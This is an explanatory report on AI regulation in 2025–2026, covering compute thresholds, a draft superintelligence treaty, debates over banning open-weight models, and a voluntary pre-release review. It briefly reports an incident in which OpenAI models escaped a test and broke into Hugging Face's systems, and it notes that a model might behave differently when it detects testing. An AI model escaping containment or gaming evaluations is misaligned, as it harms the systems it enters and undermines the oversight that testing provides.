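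The alternative is to restrict what developers need in order to build it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took this approach in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is a non-profit organisation whose leaders expect superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. The draft treaty imagines a coalition led by the United States and China, with limits that inspectors could check:

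| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed if the developer declares it and accepts monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Prohibited |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips | Allowed only in a monitored facility |

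An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations per second, so a cluster of 16 can do about 1.6 × 10^16. At full speed it would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week:

10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds

Reaching 10^24 would take a hundred times as long, or about two years. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore train a model that should have been monitored, but training a prohibited one would be very slow.

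Inspectors would not have to decide whether any model was superintelligent. But the limit is a hundredth of the American threshold for a frontier model and a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so it would cover many harmless systems. Qwen3-8B, for example, is above the limit but is small enough to run on a good laptop. Under the draft, people could keep using such models, but nobody could train another one the same way. GPT-3 falls below the limit and would have needed only monitoring.

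Proponents of the limit accept this over-inclusion because they think one mistake in the other direction could kill everyone. People who consider superintelligence distant or controllable would expect the same limit to stop a lot of useful work for little benefit. The two groups therefore disagree about how high to set the limit mostly because they disagree about the risk.

Like other compute thresholds, the limit would weaken as algorithms improved. To address this, the draft prohibits research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This brings back part of the problem that the numerical limit had solved, because officials could not decide which research was restricted by counting chips. A method that makes training more efficient may help a hospital build a small model for reading scans and also help somebody else build a dangerous one.

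A legislature could instead prohibit anyone from trying to build superintelligence. Several companies have announced that goal, so the rule could apply to them before they finished a system, and without limiting harmless training. But a company could delete the word from its website and continue the same work, and prosecutors would then have to prove what its leaders intended. People disagreed both about what to prohibit and about what form the prohibition should take.

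### "Super intelligence" as a new name for AI

In September 2026 President Trump gave the term a different meaning when he proposed "super intelligence" to the UN General Assembly as a better name for AI, because "artificial" made the technology sound fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to the first. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out that the new name was already a term of art.

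Trump made the change from "AI" to "super intelligence" official on 29 September 2026 with Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*. Federal agencies must use "super intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the order gives SI the meaning that a 2020 statute gives AI. The statute's wording is nearly the same as the OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system. Trump's January 2025 order on AI used the same provision to define "artificial intelligence", as the text on Counsel Stack shows.

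The order's definition sets no minimum level of ability, so a licence plate reader or a program that predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan can count as "super intelligence". The petition's signatories would reserve the term for machines that outperform everyone at nearly everything.

The order changes what agencies write but not the reach of federal law. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. The order could lead to further changes, because it gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of SI for Congress. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the proposal must also address possible changes to existing statutory references to AI.

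A few days after the order, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force in a Truth Social post, which Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* quotes at length. The post tasks the force with coordinating federal efforts to keep America ahead in super intelligence, and with dealing with companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. Its four leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. All four report to the president and his chief of staff.

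The quoted post does not define super intelligence, describing it only as something "many say is bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and the Internet". The term's only legal effect there is to name the subject of the force's work, and the post creates no duty for a company whose system might be superintelligent in the older sense. According to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report should be due around the beginning of February 2027.

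The first requests to the force have concerned AI that already exists. In a letter of 17 November, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), senators urged Clayton to organise a defence against cyberattacks. They cited unauthorised AI agents that had got into bank customers' accounts and flaws that AI had found in PHP, software used by millions of websites. The senators used the force's new name but called the technology "AI", since the order does not bind Congress.

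Others will have to deal with both terms. Dickey gives the example of companies that read about "SI" in federal documents while state laws, their contracts and their own policies use "AI". The two terms may refer to the same systems in only some of these settings. A careful drafter can avoid this ambiguity by citing the statutory provision. The government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* shows the need for this, because it applies the new term to 2025 orders on data centre permits and technology exports.

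The confusion could also affect the petition's condition of "strong public buy-in". Pollsters who ask Americans whether the government should prohibit super intelligence will now have to explain whether they mean a machine that outthinks everyone or the software that reads licence plates.

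## What "ban" meant in the disputes of 2025 and 2026

The petition on superintelligence asked governments to prohibit its development. Most of the other measures called bans in 2025 and 2026 concerned different acts, such as hosting a model, importing one or passing a law about one. These measures differ in which act they forbid, who they apply to, how long they last and what ends them.

A rule can forbid one step in the release or use of a model without forbidding the others. A developer trains a model and might publish its weights. A cloud company might then host the model, and businesses and agencies might buy access to it or run their own copies. If the law forbade American cloud companies to host a Chinese model, an American engineer could still run it on her own machine. American developers who were forbidden to publish weights could still sell hosted access.

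| Term | Act it usually forbids | Who must comply | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Any of the acts above | Whoever the law names | Repeal |
| Pause | Training more powerful models | Developers | A date, or a condition such as proof of safety |
| Moratorium | The same as a pause, or making and enforcing rules | Developers or governments | Usually a date |
| Licence requirement | Doing something without permission | Everyone who has no licence | Approval, for one applicant at a time |
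| Procurement rule | Buying or using a product with public money | Agencies, and sometimes their suppliers | A change in the purchasing rules |

The best-known proposal for a pause, an open letter from March 2023, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

A pause that ends only on a condition nobody can meet is in practice a permanent ban, and so is a licence requirement if the agency refuses every application. The AI Diffusion Rule's licence requirement came close to a ban on sending controlled weights to recipients based outside the United States and the allied group.

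### A moratorium on laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed barring states and local governments for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI. The proposal became known as the "AI moratorium". Companies could have gone on training and selling models as before, although the name suggests a halt to AI. The moratorium would have ended after ten years whether or not Congress had passed a federal law to replace the state ones.

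The moratorium's supporters put it in a budget bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority, but the Senate's Byrd rule bars provisions that have little to do with the budget. The Senate Commerce Committee therefore rewrote the moratorium in June 2025 so that states would have to comply with it to get money from a federal broadband programme, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

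This turned the measure into a funding condition, since a state could now keep its AI laws by giving up the money. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thought the new broadband funding was a "fig leaf" to get around the Byrd rule. Senator Ed Markey then noticed that the rewritten bill still contained the original moratorium alongside the funding condition. It was unclear whether the committee had left it in by mistake.

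The moratorium's opponents included the Republican Marjorie Taylor Greene, the Democrat Elizabeth Warren and 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans. The Senate defeated it 99 to 1 (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025, *The State of State AI Law*).

In December 2025 President Trump tried another approach and ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). A challenge does not by itself suspend a state law. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act returned to a prohibition, but a shorter and narrower one that would last three years and cover only state laws on the development of AI models.

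### Importing a model

In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful open-weight model, Senator Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. The bill would have prohibited the importation of AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China, with no end date. Many readers took "importation" to include downloading. On that reading, anyone who downloaded DeepSeek's model after the ban took effect would have broken the law.

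That reading is plausible, because American export law already treats sending a file abroad as an export. But "importation" is a poor fit for a downloadable model. Someone who downloads DeepSeek's weights from a server in the United States is copying a file that is already in the country. Using DeepSeek's website means using a model in China, and arguably imports only the answers. Read literally, the bill might have covered an engineer who ran the model privately but not one who sent company secrets to DeepSeek's servers in China.

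It is also hard to determine when a model stops being Chinese. In an essay for the Atlantic Council, the lawyer JP Schnapper-Casteras asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or a derivative that somebody later hosts in Europe. A legislature could set a numerical threshold, like the one the European Commission uses for companies that modify a model, which is a third of the computation used to train the original. Under that test, nearly all American versions of Chinese models would still count as Chinese.

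Hawley's bill was still only a proposal when the argument resumed in the summer of 2026.

### Kimi K3 and the options in Washington

In mid-June, a few days after the export order on Anthropic's models, Nathan Lambert and Kevin Xu published the op-ed *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* on their own websites. They feared that later rules might ban open source "inadvertently or intentionally". They argued that open models were the only counterweight to Anthropic and OpenAI for start-ups and universities that could not afford the leading hosted models. If the United States restricted open source because of China, they wrote, other countries would adopt Chinese models instead. They accepted that open models near the frontier were worth monitoring.

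The op-ed treats "regulate", "limit" and "ban" as roughly the same danger, and does not separate a ban on publishing weights from a ban on using Chinese weights. Its argument about start-ups applies to both bans, but its argument about other countries is stronger against a ban on publishing, which would leave foreigners with fewer American models to choose from.

On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a much lower price than comparable models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. Officials had considered four measures in 2025, but colleagues who worried about stifling innovation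 blocked all of them. Some of those colleagues had since left.

The New York Times later reported further options, which The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises. The table combines the two reports. The last column is inferred from how such measures usually work, because the government published none of the drafts.

| Option | What it would restrict | Could an American company still run its own copy of Kimi K3? |
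|---|---|---|
| Adding Chinese developers to the Commerce Department's Entity List | Supplying American goods and technology to them without a licence | Probably |
| Financial sanctions | Dealing with the sanctioned companies | Unclear |
| Stopping American cloud companies from doing business with the developers | Cloud contracts with them | Probably |
| An order on hosting | Hosting Chinese models without guaranteeing security and accepting liability | Unclear; it might count as hosting |
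| Supply-chain rules | Not reported in detail | Unclear |
| Rules for federal agencies | The models that agencies use | Yes, unless it was a supplier that the rules also covered |
| A security advisory | Nothing | Yes |

None of these clearly forbids a private person from downloading a model, as Hawley's bill seemed to do. Axios reported that an Entity List entry would "effectively" cut off American access without a licence. The list formally restricts what people send to a company, and downloading published weights sends the company nothing. But "effectively" is still reasonable, because large firms often avoid anything connected with a listed company. One of Axios's sources expected the administration to rely on this kind of pressure, using purchasing rules and threats of listing, and called it "slower and more durable" than a ban.

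The officials gave different reasons for acting, and each reason suggests a different rule:

- **Theft.** Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. If theft is the problem, the rule should cover how a company obtained the outputs, whether or not it publishes its weights.
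- **Dependence.** In a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, published by Senator Tom Cotton's office, Cotton warned that military contractors were writing software with Cursor, a coding tool partly based on a Kimi model. A procurement rule would address this directly.
- **Dangerous abilities.** The British and American government testing institutes jointly evaluated Kimi K3 and found its cyber abilities well below those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). A rule based on tested cyber abilities might not have covered the model that started the dispute.

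Cotton also cited an estimate that nearly 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. That looks too high. In a survey of founders, quoted in a letter of 22 July from the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 others, slightly under half of respondents used open-weight models from any country. At either rate, a ban on use would be expensive for start-ups.

Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, noted that the Chinese government was meanwhile considering export restrictions that could cover open-weight models. These might have stopped Chinese developers from publishing the same models that Washington was thinking of keeping out.

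### The open letter

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, began with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Palantir, Hugging Face and Mistral, but none of the three leading developers of hosted models. Google and OpenAI had signed by 27 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). By 3 August, the version on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 signatories, including Amazon but not Anthropic.

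The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including the developer's loss of control after release. But they argue that the right response "is not to prohibit open weights". They make three main points about security:

1. Attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability.
2. Outsiders can find and fix flaws in a model they can inspect.
3. If everyone depends on a few closed models, a single failure can do a lot of damage.

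An incident that month supports the first point. OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face investigated, hosted models blocked the work, so it used a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers, as Schnapper-Casteras recounts. A ban on using Chinese models would have ruled out that option.

The letter defends open-weight models in general and never mentions China, while the measures under discussion in Washington targeted Chinese companies. A company could therefore sign it and still favour restrictions on Moonshot. This may explain how OpenAI could sign even though, according to the New York Times, it and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals.

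The signatories asked the government to avoid "premature" restrictions, but they supported "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against the unlawful extraction of value from closed models. They welcomed testing but did not discuss whether it should be compulsory.

### Anthropic's statement

In a statement on 27 July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He rejected both the reported plan to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models and a ban on open-weight models "as a category". He thought the first would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals.

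Amodei's main worry was that an authoritarian government might build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. Whether anyone publishes the weights makes no difference to this risk. His second worry was that people might use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models might have serious alignment problems. He thought open weights could be riskier in these cases, because developers have little control over a model after publishing it.

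He supported three measures, which restrict different acts:

| Measure | Act restricted | Who would have to comply | Effect on open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter chip controls | Selling or smuggling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China | Sellers and smugglers | Chinese developers could train less powerful models, open or closed |
| A crackdown on distillation | Extracting a model's outputs on an industrial scale | Companies that do this | Some developers would lose a cheap way to improve their models |
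| Mandatory safety tests | Releasing a sufficiently capable model without testing it | All developers of such models | A dangerous model might have to stay unpublished |

Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition in some uses and give customers more control. He disagreed that open weights necessarily help defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly while a vaccine campaign takes years. The signatories' best examples come from computer security, where a defender can install a patch within hours. Both sides could be right about their own examples, which is a reason to test models separately for each danger.

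### Whether the limits amount to a ban

Masnick (2026) argued in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, published on Techdirt, that Amodei wanted to ban the conditions that make good open-weight models possible. Masnick had little objection to the chip controls, which predated this dispute and did not target a business model. He based his charge on the other two measures.

Masnick argued that if mandatory tests catch dangerous models, how a developer trained them does not matter for safety, so a crackdown on distillation only hurts cheaper competitors. He also thought mandatory testing could become an expensive formality that only the largest companies could afford. He doubted that Moonshot had time to distill Fable 5, which had been on general release for about three days in June and two weeks in July before Kimi K3 came out. That short period makes it unlikely that Fable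 shaped most of Kimi K3's training, but it does not rule out late fine-tuning on a small number of Fable's answers.

The best argument against calling Amodei's proposals a ban is what they would leave legal. American companies could keep using every open-weight model already available, including Kimi K3. Developers could publish new ones, and weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt from testing. The tests would apply equally to closed models, including Anthropic's own. The law firm Mishcon de Reya also reads the proposals as narrower than a ban.

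Masnick's point about distillation is right for misuse but does not answer Amodei's main reason for wanting to stop it, which is that distillation lets Chinese developers build better models than their supply of chips would allow. A safety test before release does not cover a model that a government keeps for its army. Someone who does not share this worry will mainly see the commercial benefit to Anthropic, which is real whatever Amodei's motives are. Amodei's position on unlawful distillation is close to that of the letter, whose signatories also wanted targeted legal measures.

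The charge is strongest against the mandatory tests, because the statement includes no criteria for passing. A strict tester would have to assume that users will remove an open-weight model's safeguards. An open model could therefore fail where a closed model with the same dangerous knowledge passed because of its filters. If all leading models had such knowledge, the tests would in effect ban publishing their weights, even though the rule never mentioned open weights. Amodei hoped for technical solutions and cited research on training models in modules, but wanted testing to determine whether they work.

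Anthropic's proposals therefore do not ban open-weight models, but the testing rule could become a ban on publishing the most capable ones. That would depend on the pass mark, who set it, and whether the tests measured how much a model adds to existing dangers, as NTIA recommended in 2024.

### What the government decided

According to The Decoder's summary, by August 2026 the administration had considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and limits on cloud companies, but had backed off for the time being. It turned to making American models more competitive. Industry officials expected no tough measures before Chinese leader Xi Jinping's visit in September. The listings that had seemed certain to Uren in July had not happened by August.

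The government had not promised to leave Chinese models alone. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) described the question as "far from resolved" and noted that the Entity List and the other tools were still available. The summer's dispute about a ban ended, for the moment, without a ban. The decision that did affect open-weight models came from a separate process that began before Kimi K3 existed.

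### The review order and its exemption

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after postponing a nearly identical draft in late May, as Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reported. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the review in three parts:

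1. Agencies develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and a threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence, decides which models are above it.
2. A developer may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together.
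3. Nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not before the public release. If the partners then had the model to themselves for another month, the public could wait two months in total.

The order does not distinguish between open and closed models. The framework that officials showed to selected companies at the White House on 4 August introduced that distinction. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. People briefed on it said it did not clearly define the last two terms. It also reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

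The reports differ on how wide the exemption is. Axios described it as covering open models in general, while *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described it as covering those made by American companies. The difference has little practical effect while the review is voluntary, because Chinese developers were unlikely to submit their models to the NSA, but it would matter a great deal if the review became compulsory. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials also told companies they might extend the review to open-weight models later.

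An exemption for open models is awkward in a review before release, because the developer has not yet published the model's weights. "Closed-source" must then refer to the developer's plans. For a model like Muse Spark 1.3, whose developer would not disclose its plans for the weights, an official could not have known whether the exemption applied. A developer could also offer a model as a hosted service first and publish its weights months later.

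The exemption is also hard to justify on safety grounds, because it leaves out the models for which tests before release matter most. The competition arguments for it are better, since a review could delay small developers who are trying to catch up. Yet Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, found that some open-weight developers worried about being left out, because customers might prefer closed models that looked "government-approved".

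### Whether a voluntary review works as a licence

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also called it de facto licensing. A licence normally has three features, and the review can be compared with each.

Where a licence is required, acting without one is illegal, but a developer may decline to take part in the review and still release its model. The order's promise not to require licences covers only that section of the order, and does not limit the government's other powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department issued its export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

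An ordinary licensing authority decides by criteria that applicants can know and contest. In this review, the NSA's director uses a classified test to decide which models are covered. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that developers may learn little about how the government evaluated their models and have limited ability to challenge the result. In this respect, the review protects companies less than ordinary licensing would.

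**Unlike a licence, the review does not assure a developer that it may go ahead.** The government had tested Fable 5 before its launch, outside this framework, but that had not protected Anthropic from the export order.

Developers nevertheless face considerable pressure to take part. Ropes & Gray expects that a voluntary framework with many participants could become a standard that everyone is supposed to meet, so a company that stayed out might face informal pressure or damage to its reputation. Developers had also seen from the export order what the government could do to a model it was worried about, and another developer soon agreed to a limited first release at the government's request. Taking part also has a drawback, since the framework would reportedly limit employees' access to their own model during the review.

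The review probably works much like a licence for a few companies with the most advanced closed models, because they have strong reasons not to offend the government. It does not work that way for other developers, since many companies with less advanced systems seemed likely to fall outside the framework and open-weight developers were exempt. Even for the leading companies, the evidence is indirect. The critics pointed to the secrecy and the potential for pressure, but did not cite a release that the government had refused under the framework.

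Publishing the framework would make this easier to judge. The administration said it kept the framework secret for national security reasons and because the document was still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy organisation, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but saw no reason to hide how the programme works. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner wrote. By then the White House and several leading companies had released a separate "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a voluntary step towards self-regulation. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go much further by making government approval a legal condition for releasing an advanced model.

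## Frontier models below the compute line, late 2026

California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 training operations, as did the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with fewer operations, including some that advanced the frontier in the ordinary sense. His 2020 study of scaling laws had helped make compute thresholds plausible. Kaplan (2026) added in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high.

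According to the disclosure, quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the models in many cases used "considerably less" than 10^26 operations. The post also reports a clarification from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, that the figure includes reinforcement learning and the other stages after pretraining, which California's definition also counts. If the figure had covered only pretraining, adding the later stages might have put some of these models above the line.

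### Covered companies with uncovered models

SB 53 uses the compute line to decide both which companies are frontier developers and which of their models the main duties cover. A company with more than $500 million in revenue becomes a large frontier developer by training a single model above the line. But the framework it must publish applies only to its frontier models, and it must publish a transparency report only when it releases one of those models. The July FRONTIER Act has the same structure.

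Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue has trained three models:

| Model | Training operations | Ability | Main duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10^26 | The best on the market | Framework and transparency report |
| B | 7 × 10^25 | Nearly as good as A | None |
| C | 5 × 10^24 | Good at simple tasks | None |

The company could sell B to millions of customers without publishing a transparency report. If it had never trained A, it would not be a frontier developer, despite its revenue. A competitor of the same size whose best model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train would have all the duties, even if that model was worse than B.

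Anthropic did not say which Claude models were below the line, so customers cannot tell from the disclosure which ones the state laws cover. A developer can publish safety reports on all its models, but reports on models below the line are voluntary.

The result may differ in the EU, where the threshold for systemic risk is 10^25. B is above it and C is below it, though the European Commission could still designate C if its capabilities or impact justified it. A model can therefore face the EU's heaviest duties for general-purpose models but none of California's main duties.

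### Why fewer operations were enough

Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Researchers often describe this with a simple product:

effective compute = operations × algorithmic efficiency

If better methods make training four times as efficient, a developer can match a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations with one that takes 5 × 10^25. The laws count only operations, so the new model is below the line although it is as capable as the old one.

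Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because developers need a lot of compute for the experiments that lead to better methods. The legal definitions count only the operations that went into a particular model, not experiments on other models.

Distillation also moves compute outside the count, and synthetic data can too. Suppose a developer spends 1.5 × 10^26 operations generating text with an existing model and 6 × 10^25 training a new model on it. California's definition does not mention compute used to generate training data, so the new model probably counts as 6 × 10^25 and falls below the line. Under the EU's recital, which includes synthetic data generation, the total would be 2.1 × 10^26.

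Reasoning at the time of use makes a model more capable without adding training operations. In early 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws in several jurisdictions relied on pretraining scale while companies were turning to this kind of reasoning. He also cited evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall". Pretraining at OpenAI improved rapidly again in 2026, so his warning about the laws has held up better than the suggestion that pretraining was stalling.

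Training that needs less computing is also a problem for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. BackslashN gives the example of Plan A, a proposal to make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. If leading models need less computing, smaller, unmonitored clusters might be enough to train them. Another commenter replied that how soon this matters depends on how many operations the dangerous abilities require. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has more margin than most because it prohibits training above 10^24 operations, a limit that Model B would exceed seventy times over.

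### Too many models and too few

Before the disclosure, forecasters had mostly pointed to the opposite problem, that a fixed line would cover more and more models. In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI forecast that about ten notable models would be above 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would be above the EU's threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. They also expected the number of new models above each line to grow every year.

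These forecasts start from estimates of how much computing existing models used in training. Companies often keep those figures secret, and if outsiders overestimated them for other developers' models as they did for Claude, the initial counts of models above the line were too high. The number may then grow later than forecast, but it would still grow if companies kept increasing the size of their training runs. By then, many of the models above the line would be well behind the best.

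A line can therefore cover too many models and too few at the same time. Take four invented models and a law meant for those that score at least 90 on some test of dangerous ability:

| Model | Operations | Score | Should the law cover it? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 × 10^26 | 95 | Yes | Yes |
| Q | 1.5 × 10^26 | 70 | No | Yes |
| R | 6 × 10^25 | 92 | Yes | No |
| S | 2 × 10^25 | 60 | No | No |

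A threshold of 10^26 operations wrongly includes Q and leaves out R. Lowering it to 5 × 10^25 brings in R but keeps Q, while raising it to 2 × 10^26 removes Q but still leaves out R. A compute threshold can sort models perfectly only if every model the law should cover took more operations to train than every model it should not. That condition fails once efficient methods spread unevenly between companies, and moving the threshold then only exchanges one kind of error for the other.

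### Who may move the line

Even so, some positions are better than others, and the laws differ in who can change the number.

| Law | Who changes the threshold | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, by delegated act | Up or down | When necessary to reflect the state of the art |
| California's SB 53 | The legislature, after recommendations from the Department of Technology | Up or down | Recommendations by 1 January 2027 and every year after |
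| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | An under secretary of commerce, by regulation | Up only | Review at least every two years |

A delegated act lets the Commission amend certain parts of an EU law without passing a new one. The Parliament or the Council can block it by objecting within a set period. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also use delegated acts to add benchmarks and other indicators, so it does not have to rely on the number of operations alone.

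California's department can study the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but it can only recommend changes. Its first recommendations were due less than a month after Anthropic's disclosure. The department could propose a lower compute line or a different test, but legislators would have no deadline to respond.

The July text from the US House of Representatives would have let the under secretary "by regulation increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but not lower them. A change would take effect at least 180 days after publication and apply only to duties arising from then on. Allowing only increases would have prevented the agency from gradually extending its authority to smaller companies, and it suited forecasts that the number of models would grow rapidly.

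It fits the disclosure badly. The bill told the under secretary to set each threshold to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are the main reason to lower a compute threshold. But an under secretary who found that a dangerous model had taken 6 × 10^25 operations could not have brought it under the definition without asking Congress for an amendment.

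### Testing abilities directly

SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that developers can apply before they train or deploy a model, that are simple to apply, and that outsiders can verify. These are reasonable criteria for judging any replacement for the compute threshold. Compute meets the first two well but is harder for outsiders to verify than its supporters hoped, since public estimates of Claude's training compute were far from the truth. A cloud provider, or an inspector with access to the company's records, could verify it more accurately.

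Capability tests are closer to what the laws are about. But a developer gets the result only after training at least part of the model, and the tests are becoming less useful. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that the abilities that matter for speeding up AI research were becoming harder to measure.

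As long as models fail many of the tasks in a test, a low score is evidence that they lack the ability. When the leading models solve nearly all the tasks, the test can no longer separate a model just above the legal threshold from one far above it. Harder tasks take longer to write and check, so the regulator may spend months preparing a test that the next model passes. A developer wanting to stay below the threshold would also have a reason to get a low score, and a model might behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

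A law can instead compare each model with the best ones, as the EU does in its definition of high-impact capabilities. Kumar and Manning examined a version based on training compute. A rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would capture a fairly stable 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. That number is manageable, but the rule would still miss capable models trained with less compute.

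Comparing models by ability requires a common scale. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. A law could cover any model within, say, ten points of the best publicly available model, and the threshold would rise automatically as models improved. But the best model might be one a company uses only internally. Before training a model, a developer would also have to predict how well it would score and how well competitors' models would score by the time training finished.

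### Pretraining loss as a limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure between compute and capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text before reinforcement learning. For a text of n tokens, the calculation is

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

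where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of about 0.69. A lower loss means better prediction. The measure is also called log-perplexity.

Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and expected "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross these limits until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

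Loss has a clear advantage over a count of operations because it reflects better algorithms and data as well as more computing. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis of the 13 models, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Developers can also forecast a planned model's loss fairly well from smaller models, so loss meets California's criterion of being known in advance.

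The data behind this striking acceleration are limited. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that OpenAI had used only a small amount of text and might not have corrected for a change in its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the graph's shape was an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubted but did not rule out.

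Tokenizers are a more serious problem when a law has to compare companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers the error per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 1,200, but one developer splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700:

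1,200 ÷ 1,300 ≈ 0.92

1,200 ÷ 1,700 ≈ 0.71

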